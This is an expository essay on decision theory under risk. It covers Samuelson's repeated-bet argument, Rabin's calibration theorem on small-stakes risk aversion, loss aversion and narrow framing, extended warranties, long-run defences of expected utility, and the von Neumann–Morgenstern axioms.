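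The freedom to stop makes a series more attractive. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has $190. She should refuse a single bet, because it is worth the same to her as a certain √(390 × 90), or about $187. But if she can choose whether to toss again, she can continue after a win and stop after a loss. She then finishes with $590 or $290 if she wins the first toss and $90 if she loses it. That is worth about $193 to her, so she should begin. Whelan cites a general result by Gollier that the wealth a person needs to begin falls as more rounds remain. The colleague probably didn't have this in mind, since someone who stops early can't rely on the law of large numbers. Samuelson also required anyone who accepted the series to complete it.

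### A hundred bets of $2 against $1

Samuelson thought his colleague had a sound idea but should have asked instead to divide the original bet into a hundred bets, each offering $2 against $1. The table compares the offers for a person with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.005 per dollar.

| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Worst loss | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
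| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | 50% | $100 | −$1.65 |
| 100 bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $10,000 | −$165 |
| 100 bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | $100 | $49.44 |

The two packages have the same chance of a loss, but she should accept only the package of small bets, because it removes nearly all the risk of the single bet without adding to the amount at stake. Samuelson's theorem "goes nicely into reverse" once the bets are small enough for Arrow's result about small stakes to apply.

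The same division explains how an insurance company can reduce risk. If it doubles the number of ships it insures, the most it can lose also doubles. But if it doubles the number of its owners too, each owner can lose no more than before and is less likely to suffer a large loss. The owners can also reduce their individual risk without insuring more ships, by selling half their shares to new owners.

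Samuelson's bets work the same way. Suppose a hundred people each have constant absolute risk aversion of 0.005. Each should refuse a single $200 bet, and should also refuse to take on a hundred such bets alone. But if they accept a hundred bets together and share the results equally, each person holds a hundredth of every bet, and that combined share is worth about $49 to them.

A finite series of favourable bets always carries some risk. Samuelson contrasted a casino with the owner of a lottery who has sold every ticket. The lottery owner bears no risk, but an unlucky run could still ruin the casino, even though the odds are in its favour.

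### What the theorem counts against

The theorem shows that a person can't refuse the single bet throughout the range, accept the hundred and maximise expected utility all at once, but it doesn't settle which of the three to give up. Some economists have concluded that refusing the single bet is the mistake, because the hundred bets together are so obviously good. Lopes thought the colleague's choice "eminently sensible" and counted it as one of the strongest arguments against expected utility.

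Rabin also counts this result against expected utility theory, at least as an explanation of how people behave. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, he rejects Samuelson's suggestion that people wrongly neglect tiny probabilities. The chance that the hundred bets lose more than $1,000 is 1 in 62,000, and Rabin thinks a chance that small is negligible for losses of this size. For it to matter to the colleague, a dollar would have to be worth about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much to him if he were $10,000 poorer.

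That number follows from the refusal itself. If a person with constant absolute risk aversion is indifferent between taking and refusing the single bet, each loss of $100 multiplies her marginal utility by about 1.618, so a hundred such losses multiply it by 1.618¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10²⁰. No one values money like that, so it is hard to believe that diminishing marginal utility could make anyone refuse the single bet at every level of wealth in the range. Rabin's theorem gives similar results for much smaller bets. He suggests that people refuse the single toss because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from the status quo more heavily than gains. A loss-averse person may well accept the hundred bets when he considers them together.

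This is strong evidence about why people refuse such bets, but weaker evidence about how they should choose, because a defender of expected utility can accept the whole calculation and conclude that the colleague should have taken the single toss.

Stefánsson asks, without assuming expected utility, whether the colleague's preferences are irrational. His version of the theorem assumes that the colleague refuses the single bet at every level of wealth in the range, that his preferences are transitive (if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C), and that they satisfy a dominance principle. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel gave a similar argument in 1983 and thought no one could reasonably object to its principles. Stefánsson replies that they had not distinguished between two dominance principles, one of which is much more controversial than the other.

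A state is a complete description of how everything turns out. Under state-wise dominance, a person should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. An event is a broader description that leaves some uncertainty. Under event-wise dominance, if we can divide the possibilities into events so that she would prefer the first option whichever event she learned had occurred, she should prefer it now.

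Samuelson's argument depends on event-wise dominance. The colleague would reject another bet whatever the result of the first 99 tosses, so event-wise dominance requires him to prefer 99 bets to a hundred. State-wise dominance does not require this, because in half of all the states he wins the last toss and the hundredth bet leaves him richer.

Stefánsson gives an example in which a cautious person might reject the event-wise principle. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and she can choose between two prizes.

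| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If she learned that the ticket was between 1 and 34, she might prefer B, which would then guarantee her $2,400. If she learned that it was 35 or higher, she would be indifferent. Event-wise dominance therefore requires her to prefer B before she learns anything. But before she learns anything, she will probably win nothing whichever she chooses, and she may think it worth giving up one chance in a hundred of a prize to win $1,100 more on tickets 2 to 34. Stefánsson argues that this larger prize gives her a reason to choose A.

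Anyone who allows her this preference has already given up expected utility theory. Stefánsson shows that event-wise dominance, together with the assumption that a person can compare any two options given any event, implies the sure-thing principle. This is the rule that a choice between two options should not depend on the results they share, and it is central to Savage's version of expected utility theory. Samuelson's argument therefore won't help persuade someone who rejects expected utility theory because of how it treats risk, since the argument relies on a principle she has no reason to accept.

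Her position still has a drawback. If the colleague accepts the hundred bets, he knows that after 99 tosses he will want to cancel the last one, whatever has happened. If he is free to cancel, he can foresee cancelling the 99th too, because it would then be the last, and so on back to the first. He can get the package he wants only by binding himself to complete it. This doesn't prove him irrational, since people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves.

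Stefánsson adds that a full defence of the colleague would have to justify considering the single toss by itself. People face favourable risks throughout their lives, for example when they decline an extended warranty. The philosopher Johanna Thoma stresses that a theory without event-wise dominance may require a person to refuse a bet considered by itself but accept it as one of the many they will face in life. If the colleague expects enough other favourable bets of similar size, his reason for accepting a hundred tosses is also a reason for accepting one.

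## Whether diminishing marginal utility can explain caution over small sums

Arrow showed that a person with a smooth utility curve should accept a small enough stake in any favourable bet. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 should accept an even chance of losing a stake or winning 1.1 times as much, for any stake up to about $4,545. Many people would refuse such a bet even at a stake of $100. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that concave utility cannot sensibly explain their refusal. Utility concave enough to make a person refuse small favourable bets at every level of wealth would also make her refuse large bets that almost everyone would accept.

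### How one refusal compounds

Suppose a person with concave utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at every level of wealth w. The gain must then add no more utility than the loss takes away:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Marginal utility falls as wealth rises, so each of the 110 dollars she might gain adds at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars she might lose takes away at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

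110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100).

Her marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh between w − 100 and w + 110, a range of $210. Because she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, her marginal utility must fall by at least one eleventh of its remaining value over the next $210, and so on. The table compares her with someone who has logarithmic utility and starts with $50,000.

| Extra wealth | Marginal utility of the person who refuses (at most) | Marginal utility under logarithmic utility |
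|---|---|---|
| $210 | 91% | 99.6% |
| $2,100 | 39% | 96% |
| $10,500 | 0.9% | 83% |
| $21,000 | 0.007% | 70% |

If she became $21,000 richer, another dollar would matter less than a ten-thousandth as much to her as it does now.

This limits the utility of any gain. If her marginal utility is now 1 unit per dollar, the next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that adds at most ten-elevenths of 210, and so on, for a total of no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. Her marginal utility also rises by at least a tenth with each $210 she loses, so losing $1,680 lowers her utility by at least 2,401 units. She must therefore refuse any 50–50 bet that could lose her $1,680, however much she could win. Cox and Sadiraj give this version of the proof in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*.

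Rabin's own argument is tighter and lowers the $1,680 to $1,000. The figure is lower still if she has constant absolute risk aversion and only just refuses the small bet. Her marginal utility then falls by about 17 per cent over each $210, and she will not risk $765, however large the prize.

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* lists many results of this kind. All the bets in the table are even chances.

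| Bet she refuses at every level of wealth | Bet she must then refuse |
|---|---|
| Lose $10 or gain $11 | Lose $100 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | Lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $10,000 or gain $11,000 | Lose $100,000 or gain any sum |

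Refusing Samuelson's bet of $200 against $100 throughout would commit a person to refusing an even chance of losing $200 or gaining $20,000.

She need not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Suppose she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, and we know only that her utility is not convex above that. Rabin calculates that with $340,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Her refusals imply that a dollar is worth so much less to her near $350,000 than a few thousand dollars lower that the possible gain would not make up for the possible loss, even if her marginal utility stayed constant above $350,000.

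With logarithmic utility none of this arises, because the small bet is acceptable whenever

(w + 110)(w − 100) > w²,

which is true at any wealth above $1,100. With $50,000, a person with logarithmic utility values the bet at $4.89, only 11 cents less than its expected money. To refuse it at that wealth, she would need relative risk aversion of about 45, compared with 1 for the logarithm.

### Whether people refuse small bets at every level of wealth

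Some economists reply that the theorem starts from a false premise. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, point out that a person who refuses a bet at every wealth level in a range must have at least a certain degree of risk aversion. They compare this minimum with empirical estimates and find that the absurd results appear only at degrees of risk aversion the evidence does not support. They conclude that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility.

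Someone who refuses to risk $100 to win $110 when she owns $300,000 must have a relative risk aversion of about 270. If no one is that cautious, no one who maximises the expected utility of wealth refuses the bet over the whole range of wealth, so the theorem does not apply to such people.

But if people with plausible utility functions and ordinary savings would accept the bet, as this reply implies, diminishing marginal utility cannot be why so many of them refuse it. Supposing that each person refuses only over a narrow range of wealth does not help much, because refusals across a range of just $10,000 would still imply that marginal utility falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value. It therefore matters whether people keep refusing as they get richer, which experimenters have tried to find out.

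Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, argue that comparing rich people with poor people can't settle the question, because their utility functions may differ. They instead varied how much money each person had within the experiment. Each of 590 American students made 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher expected payoff. For example, they chose between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25. They also chose between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145, which has the same possible loss of $8 and gain of $10. The students knew that dice would select one of their choices to be paid for real.

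The estimated chance of a safe choice was 68 per cent when the sure amount was $15, 56 per cent at $30, 38 per cent at $120 and 33 per cent at $135. The students were cautious with small amounts of laboratory money and risk-neutral or even risk-seeking with larger ones, so Harrison and colleagues conclude that the theorem's premise is false for these students.

The result counts against the premise, but it counts at least as much against the idea that the students were maximising the expected utility of total wealth. A student with $10,000 would need relative risk aversion of about 250 to refuse to risk $8 to win $10. Another $120 would make her only 1.2 per cent richer, which should hardly change her attitude to risk. The students more likely considered the money in the experiment by itself, in which case a loss of $8 takes more than half of $15 but only a small part of $135.

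Experiments with larger sums have found more persistent caution. In *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013) gave people six choices, each between a sure amount and an even chance of somewhat more or somewhat less.

| Place and number of people | Range of sure amounts | Possible loss and gain | Estimated share who refuse throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
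| Calcutta, 40 | 50 to 5,000 rupees | 50 and 90 rupees | 82% |
| Calcutta, 30 | 100 to 6,000 rupees | 20 and 30 rupees | 43% |
| Magdeburg, 41 | 3,000 to 110,000 euros | 100 and 110 euros | 54% |

The estimates allow for occasional mistakes. Fifty rupees was about a day's pay for the Calcutta students, so 5,000 rupees was a large sum to them. If the people in Magdeburg who refused throughout were maximising expected utility with a concave utility function, they would have to prefer €5,000 for certain to an even chance of €3,000 or about €10²².

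The samples are small, and the true figure for the second Calcutta group could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 62 per cent. The argument also depends on people refusing at all the levels between the six that Cox and colleagues tested. In Magdeburg the experimenters could offer such large sums only through an arrangement with a casino, and Harrison and colleagues object that the money may have seemed hypothetical. The Calcutta results do not have that weakness. The experiments suggest that the premise holds for many people but not for many others, and that neither group behaves as a plausible utility function of total wealth would predict.

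### Whether utility belongs to wealth or to changes in wealth

Another reply is that people do refuse small bets, but that this doesn't count against expected utility theory. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern concern gambles over "prizes" but don't specify what the prizes are. They could be levels of total wealth, as Bernoulli thought, or amounts gained and lost. Cox and Sadiraj argue that Rabin's theorem threatens only the version in which prizes are levels of wealth. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has made a similar criticism.

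To show this, Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for income y, equal to y^0.9 when y is at least 1 and to 0.9y + 0.1 below that. A person with this function needs a possible gain of at least $149 to risk $100, so she refuses to risk it for $110. She refuses whether she is rich or poor, because the function doesn't depend on her wealth. Yet she will risk $1,680 for a possible gain of $3,412, which is cautious but not absurd. Her refusals at different levels of wealth don't add up to extreme caution over larger sums, because they all depend on the same part of the curve, around zero income.

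This is logically correct, but it keeps the mathematics of expected utility without Bernoulli's explanation. If utility depends only on the change in wealth, a beggar and a banker with the same utility function must value the lottery ticket equally, which is the same problem Cramer's calculation had. Cox and Sadiraj avoid this with a second model, in which initial wealth and income are separate inputs to the utility function, so attitudes to risk can vary with wealth.

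Both models are hard to accept as advice, because they can recommend different choices between the same final outcomes when those outcomes are described differently. Suppose the person with the income function receives $100 and comes to regard it as hers. If she is then offered an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $130, she refuses. If she is instead offered a choice between $100 and an even chance of $230 or nothing, she takes the gamble. In both cases, she can have $100 more than she started with, or an even chance of $230 more or nothing. Someone who cares only about what she will own has no reason to choose differently in the two cases.

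### Loss aversion and judging bets one at a time

Utility of changes in wealth is a much more promising explanation of what people do. Rabin favours loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky brought to prominence in 1979. Suppose a person counts each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45 to her, so she refuses. She would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $2,000. Her utility has a kink at her current wealth, and the kink moves as she becomes richer, so she can keep refusing the small bet without her marginal utility falling towards zero.

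Loss aversion alone can't explain this caution, because people face many risks at once. A person who added the small bet to everything else that might happen to her wealth this year would seldom be exactly at the kink. Rabin therefore adds a second cause, often called narrow framing, the habit of judging each risky choice in isolation. Someone may refuse Samuelson's bet on each of a hundred days, but accept all hundred if they come as one offer. Rabin cites the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, who use the same idea to explain why investors demand such high returns for holding shares. Investors who won't need their money for decades are still upset by each bad year, and losses are much more common over one year than over thirty.

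Aversion to small gambles is hard to explain without narrow framing. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) proves that when people already face other risks to their wealth, and those risks are of a plausible size, no theory of choice that takes them into account can combine aversion to small gambles with respect for stochastic dominance. This applies to theories with loss aversion as well as to expected utility.

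Suppose, for example, that a person's wealth at the end of the year is uncertain. It is equally likely to be above or below some middle value, and the chance that it misses that value by more than a given sum, in either direction, halves with each $1,000 added to that sum. Now she is offered an independent bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Whatever level of wealth we pick, taking the bet makes her less likely to end the year below it. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore accept once she sees how the bet affects her total wealth, however much she dislikes losses. If she refuses, she is probably not considering her wealth as a whole.

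Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, combined the choices people in Paraguay made between moderate gambles with survey data on their incomes. If people could not save, their choices implied an average relative risk aversion of about 1.92, which is plausible. Under the more realistic assumption that they could save, and so spread a gain or loss over time, the choices implied figures in the thousands. Schechter takes this as evidence of narrow framing.

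Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop the expected utility rule but keep the assumption that people evaluate small bets as part of their total wealth. That assumption seems to contribute more to the difficulty of explaining caution over small sums than the rule for averaging utilities does.

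Economists who overlook this can make mistakes when designing experiments. If someone chooses $5 if A happens over $10 if B happens, an experimenter would like to infer that she thinks A is at least twice as likely as B. That inference may fail if $10 is worth less than twice as much to her as $5, so some experimenters pay with a 5 or 10 per cent chance of $100 instead. Under expected utility theory, the 10 per cent chance is worth exactly twice as much as the 5 per cent chance. Rabin objects that people who maximise the expected utility of wealth don't need this precaution, because they are practically risk-neutral over $10 anyway. People who are not risk-neutral over $10 are not maximising the expected utility of wealth, so there is no reason to expect the method to work on them.

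### What this means for choosing well

The theorem is no objection to expected utility as advice. For someone who values only her total wealth, it implies that she should go by expected money when the stakes are small, as Bernoulli already allowed. Few people follow this advice consistently. Buying an extended warranty, for example, usually goes against it because, as Stefánsson points out, a warranty generally costs the buyer money on average, since otherwise the seller would not offer it.

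Suppose a laptop costs $1,000, has a 5 per cent chance of breaking beyond repair in the next two years, and comes with an optional warranty for $100. The expected loss without the warranty is $50. The table shows the most that a person with logarithmic utility should pay for the warranty.

| Total wealth | Most she should pay |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50.48 |
| $5,000 | $55.48 |
| $1,500 | $80.17 |

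If she has $50,000, protection from the risk is worth 48 cents more to her than the expected loss, but the seller charges $50 more than the expected loss. She should pay the $100 price only if her wealth is less than about $1,220, including her earning power, as Bernoulli did. Insuring a house is different because losing it could take most of her wealth.

Stefánsson suggests imagining a firm that buys a hundred laptops, and guesses that most people would then decline the warranties. With these numbers, the firm would save $10,000 in premiums and expect to lose $5,000 in broken laptops. Its losses would exceed the premiums only if more than ten laptops broke, which has a chance of about 1 per cent. A household buys its phones, washing machines and laptops over many years, but the savings from declining warranties add up in the same way.

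There can still be good reasons to buy. The owner may know that she is unusually hard on laptops, or the seller may be able to repair one far more cheaply than she can. She may need the laptop for her work and have no savings and no way to borrow, in which case losing it would cost her much more than $1,000. She may also hate it when things break, and an adviser should count that feeling if she can't help having it. But she would be paying $50 more than the average loss to avoid a 5 per cent chance of the feeling, which makes sense only if she would pay about $1,000 to avoid the feeling itself.

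## Why average utility should matter for a bet taken only once

A household that declines every warranty can expect the savings to add up because it buys many appliances, but a merchant who ships his fortune only once can't rely on that. If Sempronius loads everything on one ship, he will end up with either 12,000 ducats or 4,000, never his expected wealth of 11,200. An average describes what happens over many trials, so why should it guide someone who will have only one?

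Expected utility is also an average of outcomes, only one of which will occur, so replacing money with utility does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of choosing a career, a spouse or a place to live, which people do a few times at most. Pruss (2014) thinks the best account of why expected utility matters appeals to long-run consequences, but that this account does not apply to choices that can occur only once. He adds that it justifies a policy of maximising expected utility, not the individual act.

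### The long-run defence

In its simplest form, the defence has five premises:

1. A person faces the same decision again and again, with the same options, probabilities and utilities.
2. The rounds are independent.
3. Her total utility is the sum of the utilities she gets from the rounds.
4. By the law of large numbers, her average utility per round will very probably be close to the expected utility of the option she keeps choosing.
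5. She should follow the policy that will very probably give her the highest total.

She should therefore choose the option with the highest expected utility every time. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz illustrates this with a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, for an average gain of 10p. Someone who buys it a hundred times has a 2.8 per cent chance of not making a profit, which happens if the coin lands heads 40 times or fewer. Over a thousand purchases, the chance of not making a profit is less than one in a million.

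The third premise is a problem for anyone whose utility is concave in wealth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, winning $1 million at roulette ten times brings less than ten times the utility of winning it once, so the utilities of the separate games can't simply be added together.

Utilities do add up if each result affects a different part of life. Suppose a woman spends each year's income within the year. An income of $10,000 gives her zero utility for that year, and each doubling adds one unit. Every year she can have $30,000 for certain or toss a coin for $20,000 or $40,000. The sure income gives her 1.58 units a year, and the toss gives her 1.50 on average. Over forty years, the sure income gives her 63.4 units in total, and tossing every year has only a 13 per cent chance of giving her more.

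Few people face the same decision forty times. Schwarz, in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, therefore drops the first premise and considers n decisions that may all be different. Let Uᵢ be the utility that a strategy yields in decision i, and let T be the total. Then

E[T] = E[U₁] + … + E[Uₙ],

and if the decisions are independent, the variance of T is the sum of their variances. Maximising expected utility in each decision makes every term in the first sum as large as possible, so it gives the highest average total. If no single decision dominates the rest, the central limit theorem says that T roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, when n is large.

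As a comment on Schwarz's post pointed out, the gap between the total utility and the sum of the expected utilities typically grows with √n, where n is the number of decisions, so his original claim that the total is likely to approach that sum is false. But the advantage of maximising expected utility grows faster. Suppose it beats a rival strategy by an average of d units per decision, with a standard deviation of 5d. After n decisions, the average lead is nd and the standard deviation is 5d√n. The rival then has about a 16 per cent chance of being ahead after 25 decisions, 2.3 per cent after 100 and 0.003 per cent after 400.

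This partly answers the objection about single cases. A bet that a person takes only once may still be one of several hundred independent decisions of similar size, and the argument applies to all of them together.

However, a lifetime of decisions also happens only once. The law of large numbers makes a bad total improbable but doesn't rule one out, and the fifth premise is that a small enough chance of a bad total should not deter anyone. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, warns that this may beg the question, since risk-averse people are exactly those who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability or badness would suggest.

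### Where the long run gives out

Suppose a person takes a hundred bets, each with an even chance of winning 3 units of utility or losing 1, and then one with an even chance of winning 3,000 or losing 1,000. Together, the small bets gain 100 units on average and at most 300. She has a one-half chance of losing the large bet, which would leave her behind however well the others went. Schwarz excludes such cases by assuming that no decision has far larger stakes than the rest. This seems realistic to him, but the assumption often fails for the choices that make people worry about averages, such as staking a career or a fortune.

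The risks must also be largely independent. Zhao notes that if one coin toss settles a hundred of Samuelson's bets, the bettor has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian imagine a charity that distributes an old drug against a new strain of a disease. The drug has a 1 per cent chance of working for everyone and a 99 per cent chance of working for no one. A donor could support the charity every year and never save a life, because every gift depends on the same unknown fact.

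Finally, a loss must not prevent the person from taking later bets. Schwarz's textbook describes a start-up with a 20 per cent chance of paying back ten times the investment, so that £1 returns £2 on average. An investor who puts everything she has into such a company ten times in a row has about one chance in ten million of having any money left. But suppose she receives a fresh £100,000 each year, invests only that at the same odds and keeps any winnings, so that she can invest again after a loss. Over ten years she has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, which would give her at least the £1 million she would have had by saving it all.

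### The coin that triples everything or takes it

In Schwarz's clearest example of a loss that ends play, a person starts with £1 and can stake everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets back three times her stake, and if it lands tails, she loses it all.

Suppose her utility is linear in money. Staking £1 gives her £1.50 on average, which is better than keeping £1. If she wins, the same reasoning applies to her £3, then to her £9, and so on, so she should accept every time.

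| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth if she wins every round | Chance of having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.50 | £3 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | £2.25 | £9 | 3 in 4 |
| 5 | £7.59 | £243 | 31 in 32 |
| 10 | £57.67 | £59,049 | 1,023 in 1,024 |

After ten rounds, her average wealth is about £57.67, but all of it comes from one of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, and she has nothing in the other 1,023. Planning all ten bets in advance would not change her choice, because staking everything each time is also the plan with the highest expected utility. She could avoid near-certain ruin by staking only part of her wealth each time, but with linear utility she has no reason to.

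The law of large numbers doesn't help her, because the results multiply instead of adding up. The long-run argument now counts against expected utility. Someone who keeps her £1 will be better off than someone who plays ten rounds, unless all ten land heads, so refusing will very probably do best. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, makes this point with another imaginary case and concludes that the long-run argument can't show that people should always maximise expected utility. Anyone who accepts the argument's fifth premise as a general rule must sometimes choose an option that doesn't maximise expected utility.

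A person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth refuses the first toss, as she would refuse any bet that could cost her everything. If she has other wealth that she can't lose, such as earning power, which Bernoulli counted as wealth, she should stake all her cash only while it is less than that other wealth. With £100 of other wealth, she should stake the £1 and keep going as long as she wins, but stop after five wins, when she has £243.

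Logarithmic utility therefore avoids the ruinous advice while still relying on averages. But some concave utility functions still give that advice. If utility is a power of wealth, someone with no other wealth should stake everything whenever the power is above about 0.63, meaning relative risk aversion is below 0.37. Tomasik's guess about his own giving implied relative risk aversion between 0.10 and 0.17. A donor with utility like that should accept the coin bet every time, as long as the sums stay within the range his guess covers.

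Taking the logarithm does not answer the original objection either. It changes what is averaged, but a person who takes a bet only once can still ask why she should care about the average of the logarithms.

### A defence that needs no repetition

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a person's preferences among lotteries, which may each take place only once. Write XpZ for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries. There are four axioms:

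- Completeness: for any X and Y, she prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in her view, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that she prefers XpZ to Y and Y to XqZ.
- Independence: she prefers X to Y exactly when she prefers XpZ to YpZ, for any Z and any p above 0.

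If her preferences among lotteries with finitely many prizes satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and the size of its unit.

The averaging follows from the independence axiom. Suppose a person might end up with $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000, and is indifferent between $30,000 for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of $40,000 and a 40 per cent chance of $20,000. If $40,000 has a utility of 1 and $20,000 a utility of 0, then $30,000 has a utility of 0.6, because that is the chance of $40,000 at which she finds the lottery and the certain $30,000 equally good.

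Suppose we now offer her an even chance of $30,000 or $20,000. By independence, she won't mind if we replace the $30,000 prize with the lottery she considers just as good. She then has a ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of $40,000, and otherwise gets $20,000. So she must value the original offer exactly as much as a 30 per cent chance of the best outcome. She must choose it over a 25 per cent chance, but give it up for a 35 per cent chance.

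The figure of 0.3 is the offer's expected utility, ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0. We got it by multiplying the chances of getting through two stages, without assuming that she cares about averages. The same method turns any lottery among these outcomes into a chance of the best one, and the lottery with the highest expected utility gives the highest chance.

The case for independence also applies to a bet taken only once. Suppose a person prefers X to Y and must choose one of them before a coin toss determines whether she receives her choice or Z. If she receives Z, her choice made no difference, and if she doesn't, she is better off having chosen X. Only one of these outcomes will happen, and either way she has no reason to wish she had chosen Y.

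A person who violates the axiom can also waste money. Suppose she prefers X to Y but prefers an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z. She starts with the chance of X or Z and pays $1 to replace the X in it with Y. If the coin then gives her Y, she pays another $1 to exchange it for X. She could have had the same chance of X or Z without paying anything. Someone who foresees the second trade may refuse the first, so the argument needs a more careful sequence of offers. According to Schwarz's textbook, nearly all violations of the axioms can lead a person to choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan.

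Not everyone accepts independence, and Stefánsson and Bradley describe theories that reject it by treating attitudes to risk separately from utility.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't specify which utility function a person should have. A person with linear utility who stakes everything on the tripling coin satisfies all four axioms, and so does a person with logarithmic utility who refuses. The axioms only require each person's other choices to be consistent with this one.

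It is also unclear whether the theorem's utility is the same as Bernoulli's, which was the benefit a person gets from wealth. Zhao quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as having practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Suppose someone thinks a second $10,000 would do her exactly as much good as the first, but still prefers a sure $10,000 to an even chance of $20,000. If she satisfies the axioms, the theorem gives her a concave utility function, even though the benefit of money doesn't diminish for her. To conclude that people should judge bets by their average benefit, we need the further premise that the theorem's utility function measures how good outcomes are.

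This answer to the objection depends on accepting the axioms. A person who accepts them has to rank even unrepeatable bets by the average of some utility function, because otherwise her choices would be inconsistent. The function must come from her own judgments about simpler choices, such as the 60 per cent chance above.

### One life for certain or a small chance of a thousand

In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The second option saves ten lives on average but has a 99 per cent chance of saving no one. Carlsmith thinks it is right to take this bet even if it is offered only once. He gives three arguments, using simpler choices to try to justify the bet.

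One argument divides a small chance into a series of coin tosses. Suppose a rescuer is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. She is indifferent between saving one person and an even chance of saving two. By independence, she can replace the two with an even chance of saving four, and so on. After seven tosses, she has a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128 people, which she values as much as saving one for certain. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is a higher chance of saving more people, so she must prefer it to saving one for certain.

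Carlsmith notes that the argument still works if she needs somewhat more than double at each step. She can demand quite a lot more. If she would always give up the certainty of saving one number of people in the sequence 1, 3, 8, 20, 52, 139, 373 and 1,000 for an even chance of saving the next, she is committed to the 1 per cent chance. Someone who satisfies the axioms and refuses that chance must turn down at least one of these even chances. For instance, she might choose to save 373 people for certain over an even chance of saving 1,000.

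Zhao describes an official who can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 1,000, and expects many readers to prefer the certain 400. If a rescuer's utility is the square root of the number of people she saves, she demands four times as many people saved each time the chance halves. Saving one person for certain has a utility of 1, and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 has an expected utility of 0.32, so she can refuse that chance without violating any of the four axioms. The argument shows what else she must refuse, but it can't persuade someone willing to refuse those chances too.

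Carlsmith's next argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. At first, drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people and the other balls save no one. Bob, one of the 1,000, has the same chance of survival if ball 2 saves him instead, so moving him there seems not to matter. If we keep moving people until each ball saves ten, the gamble becomes a certain rescue of ten, which is clearly better than saving one.

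But the cautious rescuer thinks moving Bob is an improvement, because it makes it more likely that someone survives while leaving his own chance unchanged. On the square-root function, the move raises the sum of the utilities over the 100 balls from 31.6 to 32.6. She also thinks rescuing ten for certain is much better than the original gamble. Rescuing ten is better than saving one too, but she can't infer from this whether the gamble is better than saving one.

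The third argument is harder for her to dismiss. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning. The certain option saves one of them at random, which gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1 per cent chance, so all of them would want her to take it. If she refuses, she has to explain why she is overriding the wishes of everyone she is trying to help.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that this argument fails if we know in advance whom the certain option would save, since that person would want her to choose it. They reply that it shouldn't matter who is saved, so giving one person the whole chance can't be better than giving everyone an equal share of it. That moral principle is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. They also say in a footnote that treating ten lives as ten times as important as one goes beyond expected utility theory.

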